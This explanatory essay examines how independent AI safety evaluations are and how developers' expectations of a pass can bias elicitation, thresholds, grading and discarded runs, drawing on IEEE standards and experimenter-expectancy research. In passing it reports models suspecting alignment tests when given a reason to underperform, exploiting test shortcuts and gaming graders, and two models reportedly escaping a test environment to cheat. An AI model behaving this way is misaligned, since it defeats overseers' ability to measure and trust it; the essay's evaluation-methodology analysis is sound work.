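# Independence of AI Safety Evaluations from Developers Who Expect Them to Pass

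## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to be independent?

A safety evaluation is a test or structured review of whether an AI model, or the way a company uses it, poses an unacceptable risk. Companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), use these evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release and what protections it needs. The company that built the model usually also designs the test, runs it, grades it and writes up the result. It usually expects a pass, meaning a result that lets it go ahead. An independent evaluation gives at least part of that work to people who did not build the model and do not gain from a pass. Arrangements differ so much in which part these people do and how free they are that calling an evaluation "independent" conveys very little without those details.

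### From a risk to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first step is to describe how the harm would happen: who the attacker is, what that person cannot do alone, and which gap the model might fill. The UK government's AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and argues that nobody can turn a test score into an assessment of risk without it. The next step is to set a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will act differently. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

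Nobody can safely test a real attack, so testers build stand-in tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives an example in its 2025 account of third-party assessment. If experts think laboratory work is the attacker's bottleneck, the test can be a set of questions about laboratory protocols. The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Testers at the AI Security Institute reword prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on the subject, break its safeguards and wrap it in software that lets it use tools. A human expert, or a second language model using an expert's marking scheme, then grades the answers. The remaining steps are to decide whether the grades put the model over the threshold, to write the report, often as a system card (the developer's published account of a model's tests and their results), and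 to decide whether to release the model.

When Anthropic tests its own model, nearly everyone involved works for the company. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the company's risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Other staff, and usually a few trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

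Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold in its policy, so that decision depends on judgement. The policy requires a full outside review only if either a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies judge whether those conditions hold.

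OpenAI works in much the same way. Under its 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards on a sufficiently dangerous model are adequate, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI still called that framework the foundation of how it manages severe risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

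The weapons example is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies or takes actions outside its assignment. Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model still work when someone attacks them, usually through red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the model or its safeguards fail. Some evaluators also review a company's safety procedures rather than any model, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes.

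A set-up that suits one kind of test can ruin another. For a capability test, the evaluator wants the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. For a safeguard test, the safeguards must be on, and the test attacker must be as well equipped as a real one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing for roughly this reason, but it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate behaviour.

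In a behaviour test, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for scheming, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose by indicating that high scores might block its deployment. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. Its good behaviour is still evidence, but weaker evidence of what it does when it doesn't suspect a test.

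### Why a pass can mislead

In all three kinds of test, a pass is usually a null result. The testers looked for a dangerous ability, a tendency to behave badly or a way past the safeguards, and did not find one, either because it was absent or because the search was poor.

Software engineers have faced this ambiguity for decades. Standard 1012 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and does its job. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) describes a simple measure, the number of faults found divided by the amount of material reviewed. A low figure may mean good software, weak checking or some of both, and IEEE advises looking at other measures before deciding which.

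A little arithmetic shows how much the quality of the search matters. Let $p$ be the chance, before testing, that a model is dangerous, and let $m$ be the chance that the test misses the danger. Assume that safe models always pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ = 20%, passing a test that misses 5% of dangerous models lowers the figure to about 1%. Passing a test that misses 80% of them lowers it only to about 17%, so the result provides almost no information. Yet both developers can truthfully write "we found no evidence of dangerous capability". The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety arguments. Absence of evidence is still some evidence of absence, in proportion to how hard and how well someone looked. The miss rate $m$ is difficult to measure, because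 measuring it directly would require a supply of models already known to be dangerous.

The amount of effort testers put in can also change the result. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have reported a much less capable model without being dishonest. OpenAI concludes that scores of this sort are lower bounds and that evaluators should label them that way.

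Checking an evaluation for errors can also make a model look less dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

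### What goes wrong in a weak test

Testing can be weak because the tester expects the model to pass. A tester who sincerely believes a model is harmless may stop eliciting once the scores look right, or recheck a surprisingly high score but accept a low one. Conflicts of interest can also weaken testing. A tester with shares in the company, a career there or a launch date to meet has a reason to prefer a pass, whether or not they notice its influence. Other testers don't know the subject, have too few days, or can access only the public version of the model.

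These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or having the model write out its reasoning before answering. The company judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. That judgement may well be right, but a reader cannot know whether the gap came from a shortage of time or from confidence that the models were far below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic added that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The more a result depends on judgement, the more hopes and expectations can influence it.

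Independence helps reduce bias from both expectations and conflicts of interest. Outside evaluators need not share the developer's expectation that a system will pass, though they have expectations of their own, and an evaluator whose reputation rests on finding problems may lean towards finding them.

Evaluators may also lack skill or access, a separate problem that independence can make worse. The AI Security Institute lists what an outside team needs to draw out a model's full abilities: a version without the training that makes it refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, the developer's own test results, and regular conversations with the staff who know the model best. A developer's employees can get most of this in-house. Skilled people without ties to the industry are also scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard,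 told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies already.

### The parts of independence

Standard 1012 offers a more exact vocabulary. IEEE divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts.

Technical independence means that the checkers did not help build the product and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, or test shared tools for faults that could hide faults in the product. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot end an inquiry early by moving the money elsewhere.

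IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of the standard, but the three parts remain in use. NASA's *SWE-141*, which requires independent software checks, lists the same three. The 2004 edition of the IEEE standard uses them to grade five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation does the checking | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
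| Modified: separate checkers report to the main contractor | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works side by side with the developers | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
| Internal: the developer's own staff, preferably not the builders | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's own staff, working within the project to check procedures | minimal | minimal | minimal |

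A developer's in-house safety team corresponds to the internal arrangement at best. For software whose failure could cost lives or cause great social or financial loss, regulations and standards generally require the classical one. The US Navy used it for Trident submarines: one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The catastrophes that AI developers describe in their own policies are at least as serious, so their usual practice falls well below what engineers in those older fields would expect. (In AI the word "embedded" has acquired a different meaning. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer with access to internal systems, as METR staff now do at Anthropic.)

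For AI evaluations, freedom to publish should be added to the IEEE scheme as a fourth part of the definition. In classical software checking, the checkers report to the organisation buying the product, which can refuse delivery. An AI developer typically arranges the check, receives the findings and decides on release itself, so a finding that stays private need not change anything. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publication as late as October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, though it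 reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then publicly disclosed all of this, as NPR reported. It had its own expertise and could disclose the conditions, but it did not control the schedule, which IEEE counts as an element of managerial independence.

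### Why developers invite outsiders and still test in-house

Developers give several reasons for bringing outsiders in, and the Frontier Model Forum sorts them into three functions.

Confirmation means that an outside evaluator checks the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. Robustness means that the evaluator tests the same safety claim with methods the evaluator chooses. Supplementation means that the evaluator lends the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who help design a test for internal use.

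The differences matter when a system card mentions "external testing". Supplementation may greatly improve a test, but it does not check the developer's claims. Confirmation does check them, but only within the developer's framework, and a reviewer who reads only the documentation cannot see mistakes that appear when the test runs. Robustness comes closest to technical independence, though the Forum allows the developer to employ the assessors if they are sufficiently separate from the internal teams running the assessments.

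The companies give similar reasons for outside review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents it as a way for the company to be accountable for decisions when it cannot publish the evidence, either because the material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. OpenAI hopes outsiders will uncover failures it did not anticipate, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

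Developers are still unwilling to hand the work over entirely. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal testing but cannot replace it. The Forum represents the companies being tested, but its reasons have some merit. An outside team needs time to learn the system and money to build new tests, and few organisations can do the work at all. Giving more people access to an unreleased model, perhaps one without its safeguards, also increases the risk of leaking trade secrets or something dangerous.

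Independence can also slow an evaluation down. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further its independent checkers were from the developers' daily work, the later their findings arrived. An AI developer can run an internal test the same afternoon training produces a new version of the model, and fix any problems it finds before an outside evaluator has signed a contract. Still, some of the time pressure on outside evaluators comes from release dates the developers set themselves.

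The best argument for in-house testing is probably that the testers know the model. IEEE gives access to staff who know the system as the benefit of testing internally, but warns that these staff may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers.

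## How much do experimenters' expectations change their results?

Psychologists have studied the effect of experimenters' expectations since the late 1950s, usually by giving experimenters false expectations and comparing the data they collect. Across several hundred of these studies, the typical effect was fairly large. It was about a third smaller in studies that controlled for cheating and recording errors, and several attempts to repeat the early experiments failed. Most of this research concerned experimenters who unknowingly gave cues to a person or an animal. Such cues matter less for an AI model, which cannot see a tester's face. But testers can also misjudge results or choose which data to collect and keep, and both can happen when they test an AI model.

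Researchers call this kind of change an expectancy effect. Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, use the term for cases where experimenters help to produce the result they expect, rather than just predicting it correctly. A developer who expects a model to pass may simply be right. To separate expectancy effects from correct predictions, the early researchers gave people expectations that had no basis in fact.

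### Rats labelled bright and dull

In one of the founding experiments, at the University of North Dakota, Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, randomly assigned five rats of the same strain to each of twelve psychology students. They falsely told six of the students that their rats had been bred for skill at mazes, and told the other six to expect poor learners. The students had to teach the rats to choose the darker arm of a T-shaped maze, with ten trials a day for five days.

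The "bright" rats did better from the start. Based on the figures in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963), a gap that large would have appeared in about 1 in 100 such experiments if the labels had made no difference. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) later reported that some of the "dull" rats would not leave the starting position. Students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently. Gentle handling may well help a rat learn, in which case the rats falsely labeled "bright" had become somewhat better learners.

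Rosenthal and Reed Lawson found the same pattern at Ohio State University with a different learning task. At the end of one of the two rat studies, Rosenthal told the students about the deception. Those with "dull" rats all found it interesting that he had fooled the other students, but believed their own rats really were dull.

In Rosenthal's other main set-up, student experimenters showed people photographs of faces cut from a news magazine and asked how successful the person in each one looked, on a scale from −10 to +10. Most people rated these faces as neutral. Rosenthal told half the experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and the other half about −5, and had them all read out the same instructions. In three of these experiments, with 30 experimenters and about 375 participants in all, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any experimenter who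 expected low ones.

The rat studies partly separate the effect of expecting a result from the effect of wanting it. The students wanted their animals to learn quickly so that they could finish and move on to the next experiment, but those who expected dull rats still got poor learning. Rosenthal took this as a sign that expectation may be the stronger influence.

Rosenthal also found that pressure can backfire. Among experimenters who worked for little or no pay, those who expected higher ratings tended to get them (a median correlation of .43). Among those with a larger incentive or more explicit instructions to bias their results, the correlation was slightly negative (−.21). He suspected that these experimenters were resisting what felt like a bribe, or protecting their scientific integrity. The experimenters were students in psychology and education courses, so the finding is weak evidence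 about employees with careers at stake. It does suggest that testers may overcorrect when they notice pressure, but have no reason to resist an expectation that feels like ordinary background knowledge.

### The dispute over replication

Other psychologists were sceptical. In *Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect* (1968), Barber and Silver reviewed 31 studies and concluded that most had not clearly demonstrated the effect. According to Holtz's history of the dispute, *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (2021), Barber and several others also tried and failed to repeat the photograph experiment.

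Rosenthal replied that a replication without a statistically significant result does not necessarily contradict an original with one, because two studies with nearly the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the conventional cut-off. He pooled the results, using techniques psychologists later called meta-analysis, and argued that together they still pointed to an effect. He was right about the statistics, but the pooled effect was probably smaller than the one in his first experiments, so the clean separation in the photograph studies is a poor guide to what usually happens.

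Some of Rosenthal's other defences are harder to assess. When Ursula Ekren's master's thesis found that experimenters' expectations had no effect on intelligence test scores, Rosenthal questioned whether her eight experimenters had absorbed the expectations she gave them. He may have been right, but the same objection can be made to almost any failed replication unless someone checks what the experimenters believe before they start.

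Barber and Silver also distinguished the investigator, who designs a study, from the experimenter, who collects the data. Rosenthal's students only collected data, so his results do not show that scientists testing their own ideas would be equally biased. In a small experiment, Jim Marcia had half the experimenters form their own hypotheses and assigned each hypothesis to a matched partner. The partners showed slightly more bias, though the difference was not statistically significant. Marcia had guessed that people might find an expectation more credible when it came from someone with prestige. If that is true, a view from senior colleagues could bias testers more than their own hunches do.

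In 1964, Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, an elementary school principal in South San Francisco, began what became known as the Pygmalion study. They had teachers at her school give a standard intelligence test disguised as a test that could predict "blooming". They used a table of random numbers to pick about 20% of the children, then casually mentioned to the teachers that these children were likely to make unusual progress. At the end of the school year, the chosen children had gained more IQ points on average than their classmates, with the largest gains in the first and second grades.

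Robert Thorndike, an educational psychologist, criticized the test. In one ordinary class, the average reasoning score was low enough to fall in the range of intellectual disability. He argued that such an implausible result cast doubt on all the other scores. Rosenthal answered that bad starting scores would not invalidate a later gain on the same test.

That reply has some merit. Both groups took the same test, and children were assigned to them at random, so the test's faults should have affected both groups about equally. But each class had only about five chosen children, and a very noisy test can produce differences between small groups by chance. A gain is also hard to interpret on a test that gives impossible scores.

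*People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997) describes a later analysis that helps explain the dispute, in which Stephen Raudenbush and A. S. Bryk examined 18 randomised replications of the Pygmalion experiment. The effect was less likely to appear when teachers already knew the children, and it was close to zero after more than two weeks of contact. Teachers apparently trusted their own impressions over a stranger's prediction. An AI developer's expectations also come from experience, often months of work with a model and its predecessors. Such expectations are more likely to be accurate than a planted label, but they are probably also harder to change when they are wrong.

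### How large the effect is

Rosenthal and Rubin gathered 345 studies in eight research areas. Rosnow and Rosenthal report the average effect size in each area as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Area of research | Studies with a significant effect in the predicted direction | Average effect ($d$) |
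|---|---|---|
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |
| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Judging people, as in the photograph studies | 27% | 0.55 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Judging physical stimuli, such as tones | 43% | 1.05 |
| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |

If expectations never mattered, about 5% of the studies would have reached significance by chance. The median share that did so across the eight areas was 39%, and the median effect was 0.70 standard deviations. An effect that large puts the average member of one group above about 76% of the other group.

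Researchers may have left failed studies unpublished, but Rosenthal and Rubin calculated that it would take more than 65,000 such studies to cancel the overall result. Selective publication alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the effect, and the National Academies have described the effect's existence as no longer in serious doubt.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The median was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations, which are easier to find even when the results are disappointing, compared with 0.82 in all other studies. It was 0.48 in studies with specific controls for cheating or recording errors. For a reasonably careful study, around 0.4 or 0.5 therefore seems a better guess than the headline 0.70. The effect also varied widely between research areas, with an average in animal learning about twelve times the one in laboratory interviews.

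### How an expectation reaches the result

Experimenters can cue their subjects. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans's success rate fell from 89% to 6% when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans also did much worse when he wore blinders or when the questioner stood further away. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question and straightened up as the right number of taps approached, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when they straightened up.

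People pick up similar cues. In experiments like the photograph studies, a screen between experimenter and participant cut the effect in half. John Adair and J. S. Epstein recorded experimenters with different expectations reading the standard instructions, then played the tapes to new participants. The recordings shifted the ratings as much as the experimenters had in person, so tone of voice alone could produce the effect.

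A 2012 experiment found this kind of influence in a well-known result. Psychologists had reported that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues, in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the test using infrared sensors to time the walkers and found no slowing. They then told half of a new group of experimenters to expect slower walking and the other half to expect faster walking. This time, participants who read the words did walk more slowly, but only when their experimenter expected them to.

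A tester's expectations can distort what they perceive or write down, even when those expectations don't affect how the subject behaves. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N rays, and many other scientists reported seeing it. During a demonstration in a darkened room, the physicist R. W. Wood secretly removed the prism that supposedly bent the rays, and Blondlot's assistant kept calling out readings.

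Rosenthal saw a milder version when he checked his experimenters' records. They made few errors, but the more biased experimenters tended to make more and larger ones in favour of their hypothesis. (He did his own calculations from the raw data, so these errors do not explain his results.)

The most useful measurements come from medicine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed clinical trials in which two assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients, but only one knew who had received the treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) covered 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. Assessors who knew which patients had been treated exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. In a companion review of outcomes on subjective rating scales, the exaggeration was 68%. Because both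 assessors judged the same patients, neither better care nor a different choice of patients can explain the gap. Most of these outcomes required judgement, however, and there is little reason to expect the same bias in outcomes that don't, such as deaths.

Expectations can affect experts' judgments too. For *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton showed each of six fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints that that examiner had judged in past cases. Some pairs now came with misleading context, such as a suspect's confession. Four of the six examiners reversed at least one earlier decision. Examiners sometimes change their decisions without misleading context, so the researchers also included pairs with no context. Six people are too few to show how often context changes a decision.

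**Choosing which data to collect or keep.** Rosnow and Rosenthal point out that scientists can dispute a published interpretation but not an observation the investigator threw away as a mistake. The investigator may have a good reason for discarding each observation, but bias comes from looking for reasons mainly when the result is unwelcome.

Suppose a dangerous model scores above a threshold in 60% of test runs. A team that runs the test once will miss the danger 40% of the time. A second team accepts a low score but treats a high score as a possible error, so it reruns the test and reports the second result. This team reports a high score only if both runs are high, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so it misses the danger 64% of the time. It does so even though every score it reports is genuine and double-checking a surprising result sounds like good practice.

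Early results can influence what experimenters do next. Rosenthal and his colleagues planted accomplices as the first two participants for some experimenters, so that their first data either matched the expectation or contradicted it. Experimenters whose first data matched then got results closer to the expected ones from the next four participants, who knew nothing about the study. Rosenthal thought that the early data had changed the experimenters' expectations and mood, and so the cues they gave. In a study without a fixed plan, early data could just as easily affect how long experimenters keep testing.

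Readers often cannot tell from published research which of these things happened. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman et al., 2015) found that studies without blinding tended to report larger effects and more significant results than blinded ones. Any of the three could produce that pattern, and teams that use blinding may also be more careful in other ways.

### What carries over to AI models

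Cueing differs the most between psychology experiments and AI evaluations. In the photograph studies, the experimenters all used the same words but conveyed their expectations through voice and manner. A typed prompt carries neither, so if two testers send the same model the same prompt with the same settings, their private beliefs cannot affect the answer. The effect sizes from psychology therefore shouldn't be applied directly to AI evaluations, since many of them depend on cues that a fixed prompt doesn't carry.

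In many tests, though, the testers write the prompts themselves or hold long conversations with the model. A tester who doubts that the model can do something may ask vaguely or give up after one poor answer. In a behaviour test, the wording may hint at which answer would count as good. Models can pick up on such hints. For example, GPT-5.5 often wrote that it suspected an alignment test when Apollo Research gave it a reason to underperform. Unlike an experimenter's unrecorded facial expressions, the exact prompts are kept in transcripts, so anyone with access to them can look for cues afterwards.

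Expectations can also change how much effort a tester makes. In Rosnow and Rosenthal's account of classrooms, teachers who expect more from a pupil are warmer to that pupil, teach them more and harder material, and allow them more time to answer. Warmth probably has little effect on a model's score, but more time and better tools can raise it a great deal, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it increased the token budget in its hacking test.

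Classroom evidence is mixed on whether teachers put more effort into children they expect to do well. Rosenthal and Jacobson doubted that their teachers had spent more time with the chosen children, because in classes where those children gained more, the others did too. For AI models, the evidence that effort improves performance is much stronger than the evidence that expectations increase effort.

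Someone deciding whether a model's answer would help an attacker, or whether a misleading statement counts as deception, can misjudge in much the same way as a clinical assessor who knows which patients got the drug. Exact scoring, as in a multiple-choice test, removes most of this problem. Using a language model as the grader removes only part of it, because the model follows a marking scheme that a person wrote. If that person's expectations made the scheme too lenient, the same error will affect every answer, and averaging over thousands of answers will not remove it.

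Choosing which results to count may be a bigger problem in AI than in psychology, because rerunning a test on a model is often easy and there are many plausible reasons to discard a run, such as a broken tool or a badly worded task. METR's reviewers had a good reason to exclude GPT-5.4's successes when the model had exploited shortcuts. A fair review would also look for failures caused by flaws in the test. A team that expected a weak model might search harder for false successes than for false failures, and so report too low a score even if it could justify every exclusion.

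The handlers of the "dull" rats are the closest parallel to a developer that expects its model to pass a dangerous-capability test. They wanted their rats to do well but expected little ability, and they found little. A safety team could likewise want to find a dangerous ability and still miss it, because nobody believed another week of work would reveal it.

Experiments can measure this directly. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe one by J. R. Burnham in which 23 experimenters each trained one rat. About half the rats had brain lesions and the rest had undergone sham surgery, but Burnham labelled some of each group falsely. This let him compare the effect of the lesion with the effect of the label. Researchers could run an AI version by giving each of several evaluation teams one of two models, one with extra training in the dangerous skill, and telling half the teams working on each model that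 earlier tests had found nothing. The difference in scores between the teams that were told this and the others with the same model would show how much the expectation mattered. Researchers could then check the teams' logs to see whether it had changed the prompts, the grading or the decision to stop.

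## Where can a developer's expectation of passing enter its evaluations?

A developer that expects its model to pass can influence the result when it chooses which risks to test, sets the threshold, elicits the model's abilities, decides when to stop, looks for bugs, discards runs, grades the answers, and interprets a score that crosses the threshold. Even when its staff make all these choices in good faith, their errors tend to push the result toward a pass, because many faults in a test for dangerous abilities make the model look safer than it is, and people who expected a safe model have little reason to look for them.

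### Why a fault can look like good news

The tool a model uses to run code might crash on a third of the tasks in a test. If the test measures how well the model helps programmers, the low score disappoints the people selling the model, and somebody soon finds the fault. If the test measures whether the model can break into computers, the crashes lower the score just as much, but a low score is a pass, and nobody investigates because everyone expected it.

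In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), researchers from the AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and several other organisations describe a hacking test of 40 puzzles, each run ten times. The score was lower than they expected, so they read some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. In several cases the model had refused a key step as too dangerous or had given up halfway. A team that expected a weak model could easily have reported the low score as inability.

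Such faults are common and often large. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from published evaluations. In some tests, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

Other faults raise scores, as when models look up answers online, exploit shortcuts or alter the code that scores them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found leaked answers and gamed graders in its own tests. A developer hoping for a low score has a strong reason to find these faults. Suppose a model truly succeeds on 50 tasks out of 100, and faults in the test create ten false successes and ten false failures. The raw score is still 50, but if the team removes only the false successes, it reports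 40.

People don't always notice faults in tests of helpfulness either. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks in a test of airline customer service had caused it to underestimate the reliability of leading models by nearly 50%. So a disappointing score makes people more likely to look for a fault, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

According to *Rethinking the Threats to Scientific Balance in Contexts of Litigation and Regulation*, scientists who study hazardous technologies usually want 95% confidence before they call a technology risky, but rarely have even 50% confidence that they would detect a risky one.

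### Choosing the risks and the threshold

Testers build evaluations for the harms they find plausible. A developer that thinks its model is very bad at persuasion won't run a persuasion test, so no result can contradict that belief. This is probably the hardest influence to detect afterwards, because a test that was never run leaves no score, transcript or discarded run.

METR acknowledged this problem in a 2024 example protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful tasks on its own. The protocol's tests would not catch a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers, or one with superhuman ability in a narrow science. No evaluator can test for everything, but readers may mistake a pass on the chosen risks for a pass on all of them.

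A developer can also test for the right risk too late. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* recounts that, during a test, two of OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, to cheat. An evaluation used only to decide whether to release a model to the public cannot prevent harm during testing. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

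Setting a threshold creates a similar problem. Crossing it may oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a launch, so the developer has a reason to set it well above anything the next model is likely to do. But a developer could set it too high without that motive. If everyone agrees that the current model is harmless, its scores start to look harmless by definition, and the developer sets the threshold above them. The test then mostly confirms the assumption behind the threshold.

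Some developers have left the threshold vague. Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that leading companies usually didn't explain what result would change their minds. If a developer hasn't written down a number, its implicit threshold can rise along with the scores.

If the threshold is set very low, a model can cross it long before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, which gives the developer a respectable argument for raising it. In its 2024 protocol, METR offered a threshold it called very conservative. It judged that a model was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe if it could only handle tasks that take a person less than an hour. On a similar measure, METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4 was about six hours.

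A threshold also needs a rule for counting successes. Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Later, according to Stein-Perlman, the company gave its models only one attempt at AI research tasks. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would have about a 65% chance of being credited with the task under the ten-try rule ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), but only a 10% chance with a single attempt.

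The developer should choose the rule that fits the harm. METR preferred average success for its own tasks because an AI acting alone would have to complete dozens of routine steps in a row, and because "at least once" results vary a lot between repeats. It thought a single success among many attempts could matter more for something like building a biological weapon. If the developer already knows roughly how the model scores under each rule, its expectations can easily affect which argument it finds convincing.

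### How hard the testers try

Models often do badly on tests of dangerous abilities until somebody works to make them do well. METR attributes this to developers training models to be helpful assistants rather than to work alone for hours with large budgets. A developer that wants a low score can therefore get one by putting little work into the model's performance, without sabotaging anything.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at success on 50% of hacking tasks, and the model succeeds on 35% with the first set of tools. Testers who expected a pass may well write up that result and move on to the next risk, even if the same model would succeed on 60% with better tools. The 35% is accurate for the original set-up but badly underestimates what an attacker could do with the model.

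Ordinary error bars would not reveal the problem, because they reflect only chance variation in the task results, not whether better tools exist. If the test had 100 tasks, the 95% range around a score of 35% would run from about 26% to 44%, entirely below the threshold.

Published elicitation gaps have been at least as large as the one in this example. Stein-Perlman describes how other researchers used better elicitation to raise a model's score on a set of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached the right conclusion from bad evidence. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that METR had already brought to 0.51, although Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own AI research test, then, against its apparent interest, recalculated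 the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were bad, so they show how large the gaps can get, not how large they usually are.

AISI has measured the effect of effort more systematically. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites evidence that good elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes later experiments that varied how many tokens a model could use on each task. About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models handle hacking tasks that would take a person roughly 14 hours, up from roughly 2.

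Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. A team that reuses last year's token budget will therefore tend to underestimate this year's model by more than it underestimated the last one. Testers whose expectations come from earlier models could easily make this mistake. On a health test, though, extra tokens didn't help, because every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

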